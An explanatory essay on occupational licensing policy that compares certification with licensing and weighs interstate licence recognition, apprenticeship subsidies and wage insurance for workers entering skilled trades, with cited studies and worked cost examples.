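Certification seems to help workers find and keep jobs about as well as a licence does. National Affairs' *Productive debate* includes the abstract of a study that used a government household survey for 2013 to 2019 and found that, among black men, licences and certifications were associated with similar reductions in spells of unemployment. Gittleman and colleagues also found that the pay premium for certified workers was at least as large as for licensed ones. Both results may arise because capable people are more likely to obtain a credential.

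Under certification, incumbents would lose their legal protection but keep their reputation. This happened to German tile layers after 2004, and the losses of long-serving employees were small. However, certification does not protect people other than the customer. A landlord who wants cheap wiring can hire an uncertified electrician, and his tenants bear the risk. Certification therefore suits carpentry or bookkeeping better than work on gas or mains electricity, unless inspectors check the result.

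### Recognising licences from other states

Some states accept licences from other states, so experienced workers who move needn't qualify again. In *Now You Can Take It with You*, Bae and Timmons (2023) studied 18 states that adopted such a policy between 2013 and 2021, looking at 21 occupations that most states license. The share of licensed people who had jobs rose by 0.98 percentage points relative to unlicensed people. Migration into these states rose by 48 per cent among people whose licences had been hardest to transfer, though from a low base of about 1.6 per cent.

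Bae and Timmons also found some evidence that licensed workers' hourly pay fell, as one would expect with more of them competing. They see little danger to quality, because the newcomers have already trained. *Occupational licensing and job mobility in the United States*, an OECD working paper, similarly finds that fewer people move for work to states with stricter licensing, although its results for earnings are mixed.

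FREOPP's *How Occupational Licensing Hurts the Poor and Holds Back Growth in America* calls recognition of other states' licences one of the most promising reforms. Recognition would let electricians follow data centre construction from state to state, which would relieve local shortages. But it would not help an office worker who has no licence to transfer. It would also recover only a little of the cost that Kleiner and Soltas found, because American workers are about ten times as likely to change occupation in a year as to change state.

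### Paying for apprenticeships

Apprentices in the trades already earn a wage, so a subsidy paid to them helps people who have found a place but can't live on the pay. Paying the subsidy to contractors instead may create additional places.

The evidence on subsidising firms to train apprentices is not encouraging. Norway's grants to firms didn't stop apprentice numbers from falling in the trades that migrants entered, although the fall might have been larger without the grants. Where a strict supervision ratio limits how many apprentices firms can take, subsidies won't add places until the state relaxes the ratio.

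Either subsidy brings newcomers into the trade sooner. Taxpayers would pay part of the training cost, and incumbents would face the extra competition earlier.

### Insuring wages

Wage insurance pays people who have to take lower-paid work part of the difference between their old and new wages. The United States has used it for some older workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. No government seems to have tried it on office workers entering a licensed trade, so the case for using it there is based on calculations.

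Suppose a clerk who earned $28 an hour becomes an apprentice at $20.50, and wage insurance covers half the gap for two years. She receives $3.75 an hour, or $15,000 over the two years, which cuts the cost of her training from $60,000 to $45,000. The wage premium she needs once she has qualified falls from $2.13 an hour to $1.60. Like a subsidy, the insurance makes the trade easier to enter and leaves incumbents less protected.

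A government could also insure workers already in the trade. If 200 newcomers pushed the wage from $30 to $25, paying each of the 1,000 existing electricians half the difference would cost $5 million a year, and paying all of it would cost $10 million. Keeping the newcomers out gives electricians the same benefit as full compensation but costs customers and excluded workers $12.9 million. In this example, opening the trade and fully compensating existing electricians would be cheaper, provided that raising the taxes cost less than the $2.9 million saved. Compensation would also address Pasquale and Vaheesan's complaint about workers who lose the reward for their training.

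Officials running the scheme would have trouble telling a pay cut caused by newcomers from one caused by a slump in building. Employers might also cut pay further if they knew the government would make up the difference. The payments would have to stop at some point, and wages might stay low after that.
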